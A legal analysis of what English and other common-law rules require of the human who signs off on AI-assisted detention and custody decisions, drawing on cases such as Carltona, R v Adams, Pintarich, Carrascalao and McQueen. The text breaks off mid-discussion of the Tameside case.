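# What the law requires of the human who signs off on AI-assisted coercive decisions

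## What is being signed, and why the law wants a person to sign it

A coercive decision is one by which the state, or someone using its powers, restrains a person's liberty or body against their will. Examples include arrest, a night in a police cell, immigration detention, refusal of bail and the forced injection of a psychiatric patient. Usually the law gives such a decision effect only when a particular human takes, authorises or signs it. This report calls that person the signer, who may be a police officer, an official, a judge or a doctor. Signers now often have an AI system's output in front of them when they decide, but most of the rules that bind them predate these systems.

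At three o'clock on a Saturday morning, a man is in custody at a police station in England because officers caught him in possession of drugs. He had no weapon and has no record of violent or serious crime. The police must decide whether to bail him in the morning or hold him for two days to make sure he comes to court on Monday. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* quotes this scenario from Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist who worked on a risk tool for Durham police. This report adds to the scenario that the police have charged the man and that a screen beside the custody officer shows the words "high risk".

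The officer has to decide something narrower than whether the man is a risk. Section 38 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, which applies in England and Wales, requires the custody officer to release a person after charge unless a listed ground applies. Under *PACE Code C 2023*, the custody officer is whichever police officer is doing that job at the time. Under the two grounds that matter here, the officer must have reasonable grounds for believing either that the man will fail to appear in court or that holding him is necessary to prevent him from committing an offence. Even then, the officer "may" authorise detention but does not have to. The officer must therefore judge both what to believe and what to do, and "high risk" does not settle either question.

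How much the label helps depends on what it measures. Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted suspects into low, medium and high risk of offending. Before the launch, BBC News reported in *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* that the test of the system had followed suspects for two years to see whether they offended. But the custody officer has to judge the risk over a weekend, and a man may be likely to offend at some point in two years without giving anyone reason to think he will do so before Monday.

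Labels can also be used for decisions other than the one they were made for. The BBC described HART as an aid to deciding who stays in custody, but the campaign group Fair Trials reports in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* that Durham police used it between 2016 and 2021 to choose between charging people and diverting them to a rehabilitation programme, a decision with a different test. In *AI and Public Law*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) warns that an official who relies on an output for a decision its makers did not intend it to support may be taking account of an irrelevant consideration, which can make the decision unlawful in English law.

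The custody officer is therefore signing for a belief and the grounds for it. Section 38 requires the officer to make a written record of those grounds as soon as practicable, normally in the man's presence, and to tell him what they are. "The system shows high risk" would be an accurate note of an output, but it is hard to see as a ground unless the officer can add why it bears on this man and this weekend.

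### Four kinds of AI output

An identity match links a face, a fingerprint or a voice to a name, and tends to come early in a case. It may be the arresting officer's only reason for picking a man out, in which case every later step depends on it. It matters less in the custody suite, but one of the grounds in section 38 is reasonable doubt about whether the man has given his real name, and a match to a different name would bear directly on that.

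A risk score is a forecast based on how other people with similar records behaved. It is evidence on a statutory question that the signer must answer, such as whether detention is necessary. That question concerns one person, so somebody has to decide what a score describing a class of people shows about that person.

When a language model summarises a custody history, a bundle of statements or a medical file, it affects the decision before the signer begins to weigh anything, and the signer may never learn what it left out. A summary therefore looks more harmless than a score but may be more dangerous. Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, reports that police forces in England and Wales were told to pause certain uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, after concerns about accuracy and about where the material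 came from.

A recommended decision ("detain") leaves the signer the least to do, because they need only agree. It also combines a forecast with a policy choice about how much risk justifies detention. The distinction between recommendations and risk scores is slim, because someone has already chosen the cut-off for a band labelled "high".

### Three kinds of rule

Some statutes, including section 38, require a named office-holder or professional to take a decision personally. Letting someone or something else take that decision is delegation. Sales objects that the person whom the legislature chose does not in fact decide, and may escape a responsibility that is properly theirs. In his view, a statutory power to delegate to another human being does not necessarily cover delegation to an automated system. English courts let decision-makers take advice so long as the advisers do not dictate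 the result, though they have also condemned a Home Secretary for acting as a rubber stamp. A custody officer may treat the label as advice and then think about the man, but an officer who has stopped thinking has delegated the decision, whatever the form shows.

Besides the statutes, there are general duties to exercise one's own judgment. Judges made most of these, and they apply whenever a public body has a choice, even if the statute doesn't specify how to make it. The breach that matters most with machines is fettering of discretion, which means treating a policy, an instruction or a tool's output as binding when the law requires a choice in each case. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a guide for civil servants, gives the example of a public body that rigidly follows its own policy and ignores the circumstances. A force order that everyone in the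 high band stays in the cells would fetter the custody officer's discretion, and so would a sergeant's own habit of always following the tool's output. Fettering is distinct from delegation, which concerns who decided rather than whether the choice was still open, but the same careless click can amount to both.

None of this makes it unlawful to start from a policy or a score. Consistency has value, and Sales notes that English judges have grown more comfortable with policies that officials apply uniformly, provided that officials can still treat unusual cases differently. He suggests that using an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker exercises meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, considers all the relevant data, and can show all of this.

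The remaining kind of rule comes from data-protection law and restricts solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and the rules apply where the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The section came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Police work comes under a separate law-enforcement regime with broadly similar safeguards, according to NI Business Info's guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. These provisions attach protections to the decision, such as rights to information, to challenge the result and to human intervention, but they do not assign the decision to any particular person.

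A person can be part of a decision without exercising any judgment in it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate from a switch. A gate is a human step that the process needs in order to produce a decision. A switch is held by someone outside the process, who can stop or change it but doesn't have to act for it to run. A compulsory signature is a gate even if the signer approves everything unread. On their reading, the wording of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires only a human in the chain, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires an overseer who is prepared and able to intervene. Often the custody officer will be the only person available for both roles. Baum and Laux think one person can hold both, but warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it.

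How all these rules fit together is unsettled, at least in England and Wales. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) records that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automated decision-making, and that public law developed to hold human officials to account. There is no general answer even to whether a public body may lawfully use such a system to perform a given statutory function. The Commission, which advises on law reform, plans a project on the subject. The systems are already in use. The Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* describes a register that listed 55 algorithmic tools in UK administrative decision-making as of 2025.

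### How a court comes to look at the signature

Judicial review is the procedure for asking a court to decide whether a public body acted lawfully. The Government Legal Department gives a decision to place someone in immigration detention as one example. The judge normally asks whether the official stayed within their legal powers, followed a fair procedure and reached a result that a reasonable official could reach, not whether the decision was the best one. In some cases, the judge also asks whether the decision was proportionate. If the decision fails any of these tests, the court will usually quash it, which means treating it as if it had never been made, and send the matter back. The official may then lawfully reach the same result through a better process.

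The Law Commission considers this procedure poorly suited to dealing with software. Sales is more hopeful and thinks existing doctrine already has some of the tools. But he too expects trouble, because judicial review relies mostly on written evidence, with little disclosure of documents and little expert evidence, and examining an opaque system may require more of both.

Habeas corpus is older and more direct. A court orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention in law, and orders release if they cannot. The court mainly examines the authority to hold the person, so it can most easily act on a signature that is missing or that came from someone without the power to give it. How far it can also act on a bad reason behind a valid signature varies between countries and has changed over time.

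### Why a person at all

Lawyers usually give four reasons for wanting a human signer, and each sets a different test of success.

The simplest reason to require a signature is that somebody must be accountable for locking a person up. The test is whether an identifiable person had the power to decide otherwise and can explain the decision in their own words. Passing this test is little evidence that the decision was right, since a sergeant can give a full and honest account of a mistake. But a signer who can only repeat the system's recommendation fails the test, even if the recommendation was correct.

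The argument from attention to the individual starts with facts about a person that the system never received or never learned to use. The man may look after a disabled parent, or may have just moved away from the people who sold him the drugs. Sales adds that some legal tests require evaluation, such as whether someone is a danger to the community, and in late 2025 he judged AI ill suited to them. That point may weaken as the systems improve, but the duty to consider the particulars of the case does not depend on it. The test here is whether such a fact, had it come up, could have changed the outcome.

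Dignity is a different kind of reason, because it concerns how the state treats the man as well as what it does to him. Sales sees value in being listened to by another human being. He also objects that models which predict from past behaviour leave out a person's capacity to break with it. On this view, human sign-off succeeds when the man has been heard by someone able to respond to him, and better forecasts are no substitute. A tired officer at three in the morning may not treat him with much dignity, however, and Sales accepts that good software might help the state see individuals more clearly than its broad categories now allow.

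The last argument for requiring a signer is error correction, meaning that the signer catches the machine's bad results. This can be tested by checking whether the signer and the system together make fewer mistakes than the system would alone. The main threat is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. The officer who holds the man because of the word "high" shows this bias, as does an officer who sees "low" and never opens the file. Human judgment also has faults, including whim and inconsistency, which software can reduce. If signers mostly changed good results into bad ones, this argument would favour removing them, and only the other three arguments could support keeping them.

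The same instruction can satisfy one test and fail another. A police force that wants fewer errors, and believes its officers usually do worse when they depart from the score, might tell them never to depart from it. A court concerned with attention to the individual would call that instruction a fetter on the officers' discretion.

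## Finding out who must decide in person

Before weighing an AI output, a signer needs to know whether the law has given the decision to them in particular. If it has, neither a colleague's judgment nor a program's can replace theirs. If the law has given the decision to a department or its political head, other people may be able to take it, and the signer needs to know which people and whether a computer could ever take it instead. Statutes often don't specify this. Many British Acts give a power to "the Secretary of State", a senior government minister, although everyone involved expects a civil servant to use it.

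### When an official counts as the minister

In Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), the owners of a factory requisitioned under wartime regulations objected that a civil servant at the Ministry of Works and Planning had made the order without the minister considering the matter. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. The case note *Carltona – A Matter of Intention* sets out the reasoning in Lord Greene's judgment. Ministers have too many functions to attend to all of them, so officials normally carry them out under the minister's authority, and the minister answers to Parliament for the results. Under what is now called the Carltona principle, English law treats the official's decision as the minister's own.

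The public lawyer Paul Daly explains in *Escape from Carltona* (Administrative Law Matters, 2020) that the official acts as the minister rather than as a delegate, so the rule against delegation does not apply. The principle still has limits. Lord Greene expected a minister to answer to Parliament for giving an important matter to someone too junior, and in a later case, Castle v DPP, a judge required the official to be properly qualified to make the judgment. The principle also does not apply where a statute makes the person using the power independent of the minister, because the minister can no longer answer for what that person does. Courts have applied similar reasoning to police forces, so a senior officer who is given a power by statute does not always have to use it in person.

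### R v Adams

In July 1973, the British government interned Gerry Adams, later president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. Internment was detention without trial under the Detention of Terrorists (Northern Ireland) Order 1972. It began with an "interim custody order" against a person whom the Secretary of State suspected of involvement in terrorism. The authorities had to release the person within 28 days unless the Chief Constable referred the case to a commissioner, who could order further detention.

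A Minister of State, one rank below the Secretary of State, signed the order against Adams. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had ever considered the case, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment R v Adams (Northern Ireland) [2020] UKSC 19*. Adams twice tried to escape, and in 1975 courts convicted him of attempting to escape from lawful custody and sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

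Decades later, the government released a legal opinion from July 1974 under its rule on publishing papers after 30 years. In it, JBE Hutton QC, then legal adviser to the Attorney General, suggested that an order was valid only if the Secretary of State had considered the matter personally. Adams appealed against his convictions. Escaping from custody is an offence only if the custody is lawful, so his convictions depended on who had made the order. The Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland applied Carltona and dismissed the appeal. In May 2020, all five Supreme Court justices who heard the case disagreed with that decision.

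Their reasons rest mainly on two short paragraphs. Article 4(1) of the 1972 Order allowed the Secretary of State to make an interim custody order where it "appears to the Secretary of State" that someone is suspected of terrorism. Article 4(2) required a Secretary of State, a Minister of State or an Under Secretary of State to sign any such order "of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, saw no reason for the Order to deal with making and signing separately unless different people could do them. He also read the words "of the Secretary of State" to mean that the order was personal to that minister, whoever signed it.

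The UK Supreme Court's official summary, *R v Adams (Appellant) (Northern Ireland)* (2020), gives two further considerations that supported this reading. The first was the gravity of a power to detain people without trial, possibly indefinitely. Lord Kerr held that an earlier judge had been wrong to treat seriousness as irrelevant to whether Carltona applies. The second was workload. A later Secretary of State, Merlyn Rees, made all such orders himself from March 1974, so the task could hardly have been impossible eight months earlier.

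The seriousness of the decision would probably not have been enough on its own to require the minister to decide in person. In Doody, a case about how long life prisoners must serve, the courts had let a junior minister act for the Home Secretary, because the statute did not require a personal decision and the evidence showed that making one would be a considerable burden. Lord Kerr distinguished Doody and did not overrule it.

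The court held that the order was invalid and the detention unlawful, and it quashed both convictions. The 1972 Order expressly allowed a Minister of State to sign, but the one person who could make the decision had not made it. The government later confused signing with deciding. It wrote that the detention was unlawful because Whitelaw had not personally signed the order, which was never required. For anyone who signs after reading an AI recommendation, the case is a warning that a valid signature does not show that the right person decided.

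### The critics, and Parliament's attempts to reverse the case

Richard Ekins, an Oxford law professor, and Stephen Laws, a former head of the office that drafts government bills, attacked the judgment within two weeks. In a later paper, *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* (2025), they argue that the court misread the 1972 Order and unsettled a principle on which British government depends. They also object that the court invited compensation claims from hundreds of former internees over detentions they believe were lawful.

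Lord Howell, a Minister of State from 1972 to 1974, supplied a good textual argument for their side. He writes in Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* that the 1972 Order authorised him to sign "and thus to make" these orders. On that reading, the purpose of Article 4(2) is to keep the power with ministers rather than civil servants. This is a plausible account of what the drafters wanted, but it has to treat making and signing an order as one act, even though they appear in separate paragraphs of the text.

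Daly thinks the alarm is overdone. Courts in several countries had long accepted that statutory language can displace Carltona, and in his view Adams only made explicit that serious consequences for an individual count towards a personal duty. But he criticises Lord Kerr's suggestion that there is no legal presumption in favour of Carltona. The court did not need to settle that point to decide the case, so it does not bind later judges, but it matters in practice. If there is a presumption, officials can act for the minister when the statute is silent, whereas without one a court has to work out the answer from the wording, the scheme of the Act and the gravity of the power.

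Parliament sided with the critics in 2023 by passing sections 46 and 47 of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act. The minister responsible explained in debate that the sections would retrospectively validate the old orders and bar civil claims and applications for compensation (Parallel Parliament, *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Bill Debate*, 2023). The sections did not restore Adams's convictions. Ekins and Laws stress that both Houses agreed to them without a vote.

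A former internee, Patrick Fitzsimmons, challenged the two sections. In February 2024, the High Court in Northern Ireland declared that their retrospective effect made them incompatible with the rights to a fair hearing and to the protection of property under the European Convention on Human Rights. Ekins and Laws reply that the sections came into force before any court had heard a compensation claim, and that Parliament was restoring the law as people had understood it for nearly half a century. Under the UK's Human Rights Act, a declaration of incompatibility leaves the statute in force, and ministers and Parliament decide how to respond. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 dropped its predecessor's appeal and proposed to repeal the sections by ministerial order. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was reconsidering its earlier support for that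 order, according to its *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support* (2026).

The government is now trying to achieve much the same result through clauses 89 and 90 of its Northern Ireland Troubles Bill. These would treat an interim custody order made by a junior minister as the Secretary of State's own, and as having always been so. One effect would be to deny Adams compensation. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the government argues that this corrects an error and is compatible with the Convention. But the new clauses are also retrospective, so they could well face the objection that defeated the old ones. MPs passed the Bill by 330 to 178 in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026). The House of Lords debated its general principles on 2 December,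 as 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026) reports, and the Bill is not yet law.

Even if the bill passes, its clauses, as the government describes them, concern only internment orders from the 1970s. Courts could still apply Lord Kerr's way of reading a statute to every other power to detain. The government also argues that Whitelaw would have made the same decision on the same papers. That may well be true, and it bears on whether Adams deserves money, but it did not make the order valid. A signer who leaves a personal decision to a program should not expect a court to uphold that decision because they can show they would have agreed with the program.

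### Whether a program can stand in for an official

Sales argues that nobody can assume software may act as the minister just because an official can. The Carltona principle covers properly authorised officers of a department, and he doubts that either it or a power to delegate to people extends to an automated system. His main reason is that legislators have seldom considered automation when writing modern statutes and did not consider it at all in older ones. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to use software to make the decision.

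Sales expects little difficulty when a human actively makes the decision and uses AI as an aid. Difficulty arises when the human takes no part in individual cases or only supervises the system. A police force that decided each case by risk score alone would need legal authority to do so, even if an officer's name still appeared on every form.

There are arguments for extending Carltona to software. Lord Greene's point about volume is even stronger for a department that now handles millions of cases, and a minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad system much as for choosing an official who was too junior. Courts also apply old Acts to later inventions, a doctrine Sales mentions when discussing the factors a decision-maker must consider. But Carltona works because the official belongs to the department, acts under the minister's authority and can be called to explain what they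 did. Software can produce a record of its operation, but it holds no office and has no duty to explain its decisions. For detention, the seriousness of the decision, which counted in Adams, would be a further reason against extending the principle. Sales does not go as far as saying that a court could never extend it.

Some legislatures have expressly addressed whether a computer may decide. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions on benefits and related matters if an officer is responsible for its operation. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, mainly about visas, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision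 allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

These provisions give Sales some support, since they would be less necessary if software could already act as the minister. But the support is limited, because legislators sometimes write down a power merely to remove doubt. The German rule is the most useful comparison for coercive decisions. A custody officer who "may" detain has discretion, so that decision would fall outside section 35a even if another German law allowed automation. English law has no equivalent general rule, but the rule against fettering discretion raises a similar worry that a fixed program may leave no room for the choice Parliament required.

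### Whether the output is a decision at all

Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian tax dispute, raised a more basic difficulty. Mr Pintarich owed a large tax debt plus interest. A tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000 by a set date. According to the letter, the figure included the interest. Mr Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

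Two of the three judges in the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision of this kind needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had not concluded that the office should give up the interest, so Mr Pintarich had no decision to rely on. The majority regarded the circumstances as unusual and did not expect their ruling to make official letters generally unreliable.

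Justice Duncan Kerr (not the Lord Kerr of Adams) dissented. He thought that complex decisions without human thought were becoming ordinary, and that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies actually decide. He would have looked at what the tax office had outwardly done. Otherwise, an agency could send someone a clear decision and later escape it by saying that no official had reached it in their own mind, which the recipient cannot check.

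His worry is strong when a person has relied on good news from the state. A prisoner's interest is usually the opposite. They may want to show that nobody reached a conclusion about them, because the state then has no decision to justify holding them. The majority's test would help that prisoner. The dissent would not necessarily hurt them, since a court could accept that a program's output was a decision and still find it unlawful because the statute gave the decision to a person. Whether something is a decision is a separate question from whether the right person made it, and Adams was decided on the second question.

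Pintarich does not bind courts in the United Kingdom, though Sales expects them to face the same issue. It also does not resolve the most common case, in which a signer glances at "detain" and clicks "approve". That signer has had some mental process, however thin, and the majority did not need to say how much thought a decision requires. A different line of cases deals with how much a minister or other signer must read before deciding.

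### Reading the statute

The following steps draw mainly on the English cases, and courts elsewhere may weigh the same words differently.

1. Find the provision that creates the power, and note whom it names. If another provision deals with signing, read it separately, because the person who may sign may not be the person who must decide.

2. Look for words that make the duty personal. The clearest are "taken personally by", which section 30 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 uses for certain warrants, and "acting in person", in section 97 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002. A requirement that a doctor has "personally examined" someone belongs in the same group. "It appears to the Secretary of State" is much weaker by itself, since the regulation in Carltona used similar language.

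3. Look for words that let others act, such as "an officer acting under his authority" or "a person authorised by". Then compare the neighbouring provisions. The Immigration Act 1971 excluded people acting under the minister's authority from three powers, and in Oladehinde the House of Lords took the absence of those words elsewhere as a sign that officials could issue notices of intention to deport.

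4. If the wording is still unclear, consider how serious the power is and whether the named person could realistically handle every case. A grave power and a small caseload point towards a personal duty.

5. Ask about software separately. A clause that lets officials act does not necessarily let a computer act, so look for one that mentions computers or automated decisions, and check that it covers this particular power. Without one, the cautious course is to use the system only for advice.

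Under section 38 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, the custody officer decides whether to hold the man until Monday. The section contains no clause allowing a computer to decide. Another officer may take over the post during the night, but whoever holds it when the decision is due has to make it.

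## How much the signer must read, ask and think

Statutes that name a decision-maker seldom specify what that person must read. Section 38 requires the custody officer to have reasonable grounds for a belief, but it leaves open whether the officer must read the man's file or may rely on a printout. Judges have had to decide this, mostly in disputes about ministers who signed after reading a summary instead of the file. The same problem arises when an AI writes the summary.

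Chief Justice Hughes gave a much-quoted statement of the duty in the US Supreme Court case Morgan v United States (1936), writing that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the maximum rates that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a full hearing, but the agents alleged that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him. The Court sent the case back so that the agents could try to prove their allegation.

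Hughes meant less by this than the words suggest. He accepted that an examiner could take the evidence and that competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, provided that the person deciding then considered it. When the case returned in 1938, it emerged that the Secretary had dipped into the bulky record, read the agents' briefs and conferred with the staff who had analysed the evidence. The court found no fault with that, but struck down the order because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. Morgan concerned a statutory hearing, so it does not directly govern a police officer deciding at a desk, but Australian courts have reached similar views about decisions made on paper.

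### What it means to consider a case

In Tickner v Chapman (1995), an Australian minister had banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia to protect an Aboriginal site. A statute required him to consider a report and the representations attached to it. Some of the material bore a warning that only women should read it, so a woman on his staff read it for him. The Full Court of the Federal Court held that he had not done what the statute required. Chief Justice Black described consideration as "an active intellectual process" directed at the document. Justice Burchett added that a minister may have help finding out what the papers contain, but may not simply adopt someone else's assessment of what they are worth.

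Burchett's distinction is useful for sorting AI outputs. A summary is meant to describe what is in the file, while a risk score or recommendation assesses the significance of those contents. A signer who adopts that assessment without forming their own view has skipped the part of the job that Burchett thought only the signer could do.

The same court, the Federal Court of Australia, went further in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, it had set aside the cancellation of two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from immigration detention. The men were still in detention that evening when the immigration minister cancelled both visas again, using a power that only he could use and that did not require him to hear from them first. When they challenged the new decisions, the court reconstructed the evening from emails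 and text messages.

| | Mr Taulahi | Mr Carrascalao | Both files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate pages | 330 | 370 | 700 |
| Department emailed the file | 7:43 pm | 7:37 pm | from 7:37 pm |
| Minister decided | 8:18 pm | 8:25 pm | by 8:25 pm |
| Most time available | 35 minutes | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Time per page | 6.4 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

The figures in the first two columns overstate the time the minister had for each page, because each assumes that he read only that file. All the figures assume that he began reading as soon as the department sent the papers, although his staff presumably had to print them first. Both files included the same 65-page copy of that afternoon's judgment, but counting it only once still leaves him about four and a half seconds a page.

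The court concluded that the minister had not engaged in an active intellectual process. It set aside both decisions and ordered the men's release. It stressed that judges will not make such a finding lightly and that the person challenging the decision must prove it with clear evidence. The minister had dealt with both cases earlier in the year and may have remembered something of them, but he gave no evidence about what he remembered. Donnelly (2018) criticises the judgment in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits* but accepts that the minister had not engaged with the cases as a whole.

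This does not imply that a signer must spend a minimum number of seconds on each page. Most of the 700 pages were attachments. The department's submissions and draft reasons came to 41 pages for the two men together, so 48 minutes gave the minister about 70 seconds for each of those pages, which a practised reader could manage. The difficulty was that the department had asked him to sign "after considering all of the material", and he signed a page stating that he had considered all the information before him. The department had pointed him to the attachments, so he at least had to decide whether he needed to open them.

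### The minister who read 28 pages

That detail became important seven years later in the case of Joseph McQueen, an American living in Australia. He lost his visa automatically after failing the statutory character test, and he asked the minister to restore it. His supporting material ran to 213 pages and included a handwritten plea, letters from his partner and children, and a parole board's finding that he would not be an unacceptable risk to the community. The department gave the minister all of it, with a 13-page summary and a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing. The minister read only the summary and the draft before refusing.

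The minister could have left the decision to an official. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental Advice in Ministerial Decision Making* points out that by making it himself, he deprived McQueen of an appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The lower courts thought that a minister who chose to decide personally had to read McQueen's own representations, because they were meant to persuade and a summary could weaken them.

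All seven judges of the High Court of Australia, in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), disagreed. The statute did not prescribe how the minister should inform himself, so he could rely on a summary alone if it was accurate and contained "a full account of the essential content". The lower courts had given examples of what the minister missed, such as the handwriting and emotional tone of the letters. The High Court accepted that these might have left a different impression on him but regarded them as matters of elaboration. McQueen had not identified any important point that the summary left out or got wrong.

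Under the judgment, a minister can usually rely on a summary instead of reading the original documents. But if the summary omits a material fact that he was bound to consider, he has failed to consider it, and his ignorance is no defence. The judges also kept two limits that the Federal Court had set in Carrascalao. A summary may not be enough where the original makes an argument that would lose its force in summary, and a minister whose department directs him to a document must at least consider whether to read it. The High Court explained the result in Carrascalao by the second limit. Parliament can always require a decision-maker to read particular documents.

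The Australian judges treated the department's collective knowledge as the minister's own, but English law may be stricter. In R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health (2005), which concerned a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal in England rejected the idea that a minister who knew nothing about a matter could lawfully decide it because officials knew all about it. Officials could decide what to leave out of a briefing, but the minister had to know enough to make the decision. An English signer should therefore be cautious about assuming that information counts as considered just because it is somewhere on the system.

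### Whether an AI summary would do

The minister in McQueen relied on a summary by civil servants. The High Court of Australia asked whether the text was accurate and complete, and that test does not depend on who wrote the summary. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, who wrote separately, added that preparing a summary is not part of exercising the statutory power. On that view, a signer does not delegate the decision to a language model by reading its summary.

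However, the majority reasoned from the relationship between a minister and a department, in which officials bring experience to the file and the minister takes on their mistakes, and a program arguably has no place in that relationship. But if an official passes a machine-written summary to the minister, a court could treat it as the department's work and its errors as the minister's. The risk that the summary is wrong is probably a stronger objection than the fact that a program wrote it.

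Nobody in McQueen showed that the summary was inaccurate, but there is evidence of inaccurate summaries at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British campaign group commissioned, examines two systems there. One summarises what asylum seekers have told the department, and the other searches for information about the countries they have fled. In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the case summaries were inaccurate. Asylum decisions are not themselves coercive, but a refusal can lead to detention and removal, and a similar tool could as easily summarise a custody record.

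At that rate, an official who read ten summaries would have about a 61% chance of seeing at least one inaccurate summary, if the errors fell at random. They would have to check the sources to know which. The opinion points out that the published figures do not explain what counted as inaccurate, or whether the model had invented something or summarised it badly. The error rate also needs to be compared with that of summaries written by officials, who make mistakes too. It comes from a pilot that the Home Office reported on in April 2025, so a newer model may do better. But a signer who does not know how a summary was checked cannot tell from an error rate whether that summary is accurate.

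The opinion also finds that the summarising tool gives officials no way to cross-reference its output. The minister in McQueen had a summary with pinpoint references to the underlying papers, which he could have followed but did not. Both Home Office tools write new text instead of indexing or organising existing material, so such references matter more. An official who reads that an applicant "gave inconsistent dates" needs to be able to find the two answers and check whether they conflict.

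McQueen also creates a problem for the person affected by the decision. Jagot and Beech-Jones held that anyone challenging the decision must identify the important matter that the summary failed to convey. In that case, McQueen could compare the summary with the original material because the court had both. According to the Open Rights Group opinion, the Home Office does not show asylum seekers the AI output, and the lawyers who wrote the opinion understand that it does not even tell them it will use AI. Those asylum seekers are unlikely to know that there is a summary to check. If courts extend McQueen to machine-written summaries, they should also require disclosure of the summary, because otherwise the condition that it be accurate will be very hard to enforce.

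An AI summary is therefore most defensible as a guide to the file. A signer can rely on it more heavily where someone has checked it against the source, or where it condenses routine material such as a list of court dates. The detained person's own account, however, is often short and may contain an argument, and it is the part of the file that a signer would find hardest to justify leaving unread.

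### Keeping the outcome open

A signer can read every page and still decide unlawfully if the result was fixed beforehand. Australian courts now use the phrase "proper, genuine and realistic consideration" when they ask how carefully someone read a file, but it began in a 1987 case about prejudging the result. Justice Gummow said that an immigration official applying a policy had to give this kind of consideration and be ready to depart from the policy in a proper case.

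H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government (1970) is the leading English example of a decision-maker letting someone else decide. A company wanted to extract sand and gravel from good farmland, and the housing minister had to decide its planning appeal. His policy was to refuse such applications if the Minister of Agriculture objected. The Minister of Agriculture did object, so the housing minister refused the application. The court quashed the decision. The housing minister could take agricultural advice and give it great weight, but his policy had given the Minister of Agriculture a veto.

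It is easy to imagine a similar policy at a police station, such as "detain everyone in the high band unless the tool is down" or "release only if the score is low". The policy in Lavender at least gave the veto to another minister, who could listen to the company and change his mind. A signer who follows the tool without being ordered to is closer to the Home Secretary in Walsh (1992), whom the court condemned as a rubber stamp.

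The cases forbid a practice under which nothing the person could say would change the decision. A signer may follow good advice a hundred times in a row and have thought about it each time, so agreement is not evidence of either fault.

These cases underlie the conditions Sales sets for lawful use: real oversight, the authority and competence to change the result, and consideration of all relevant data. The conditions come from a lecture and do not bind any court, but they follow closely from existing law, and to meet each one a police force or government department must do something fairly specific.

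An officer's authority to depart from a score can disappear in practice without anyone formally removing it. Suppose custody officers can follow the score with one click but must wake an inspector for approval each time they depart from it. Both outcomes are lawful, but departing from the score is much more trouble. Competence also requires more than rank, because an officer who does not know what "high risk" measures cannot sensibly decide how much weight it deserves.

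The condition about data looks stricter than McQueen, where a minister could leave 213 pages unread. The two are consistent if data can be "considered" through a reliable summary of its substance, and Sales does not appear to require a signer to inspect every underlying record. He does expect the signer to attend to facts that the system was never trained to use. He suggests that the rule against fettering may confine AI to a supporting role in discretionary decisions, for example as a triage system that flags matters for a person to examine more closely. He worries that constant reliance on a system's forecasts will cause "judgmental atrophy", so that the officer loses both the inclination and the ability to disagree.

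Having to really think about every case limits how much time an officer can save by using the tool. A good summary still makes information quicker to find, and a flag can direct attention to the cases that need most of it. But the law forbids a department from saving time by having officers think less about whether to detain someone.

### The duty to find out more

Sometimes the important information is not in the signer's file. The English authority on this is Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council, which the House of Lords decided in 1976. Huq (2026) recounts the facts in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils, and drop its predecessor's approved plan to replace them. Keeping them meant selecting pupils in a hurry, and teachers had threatened not to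 cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

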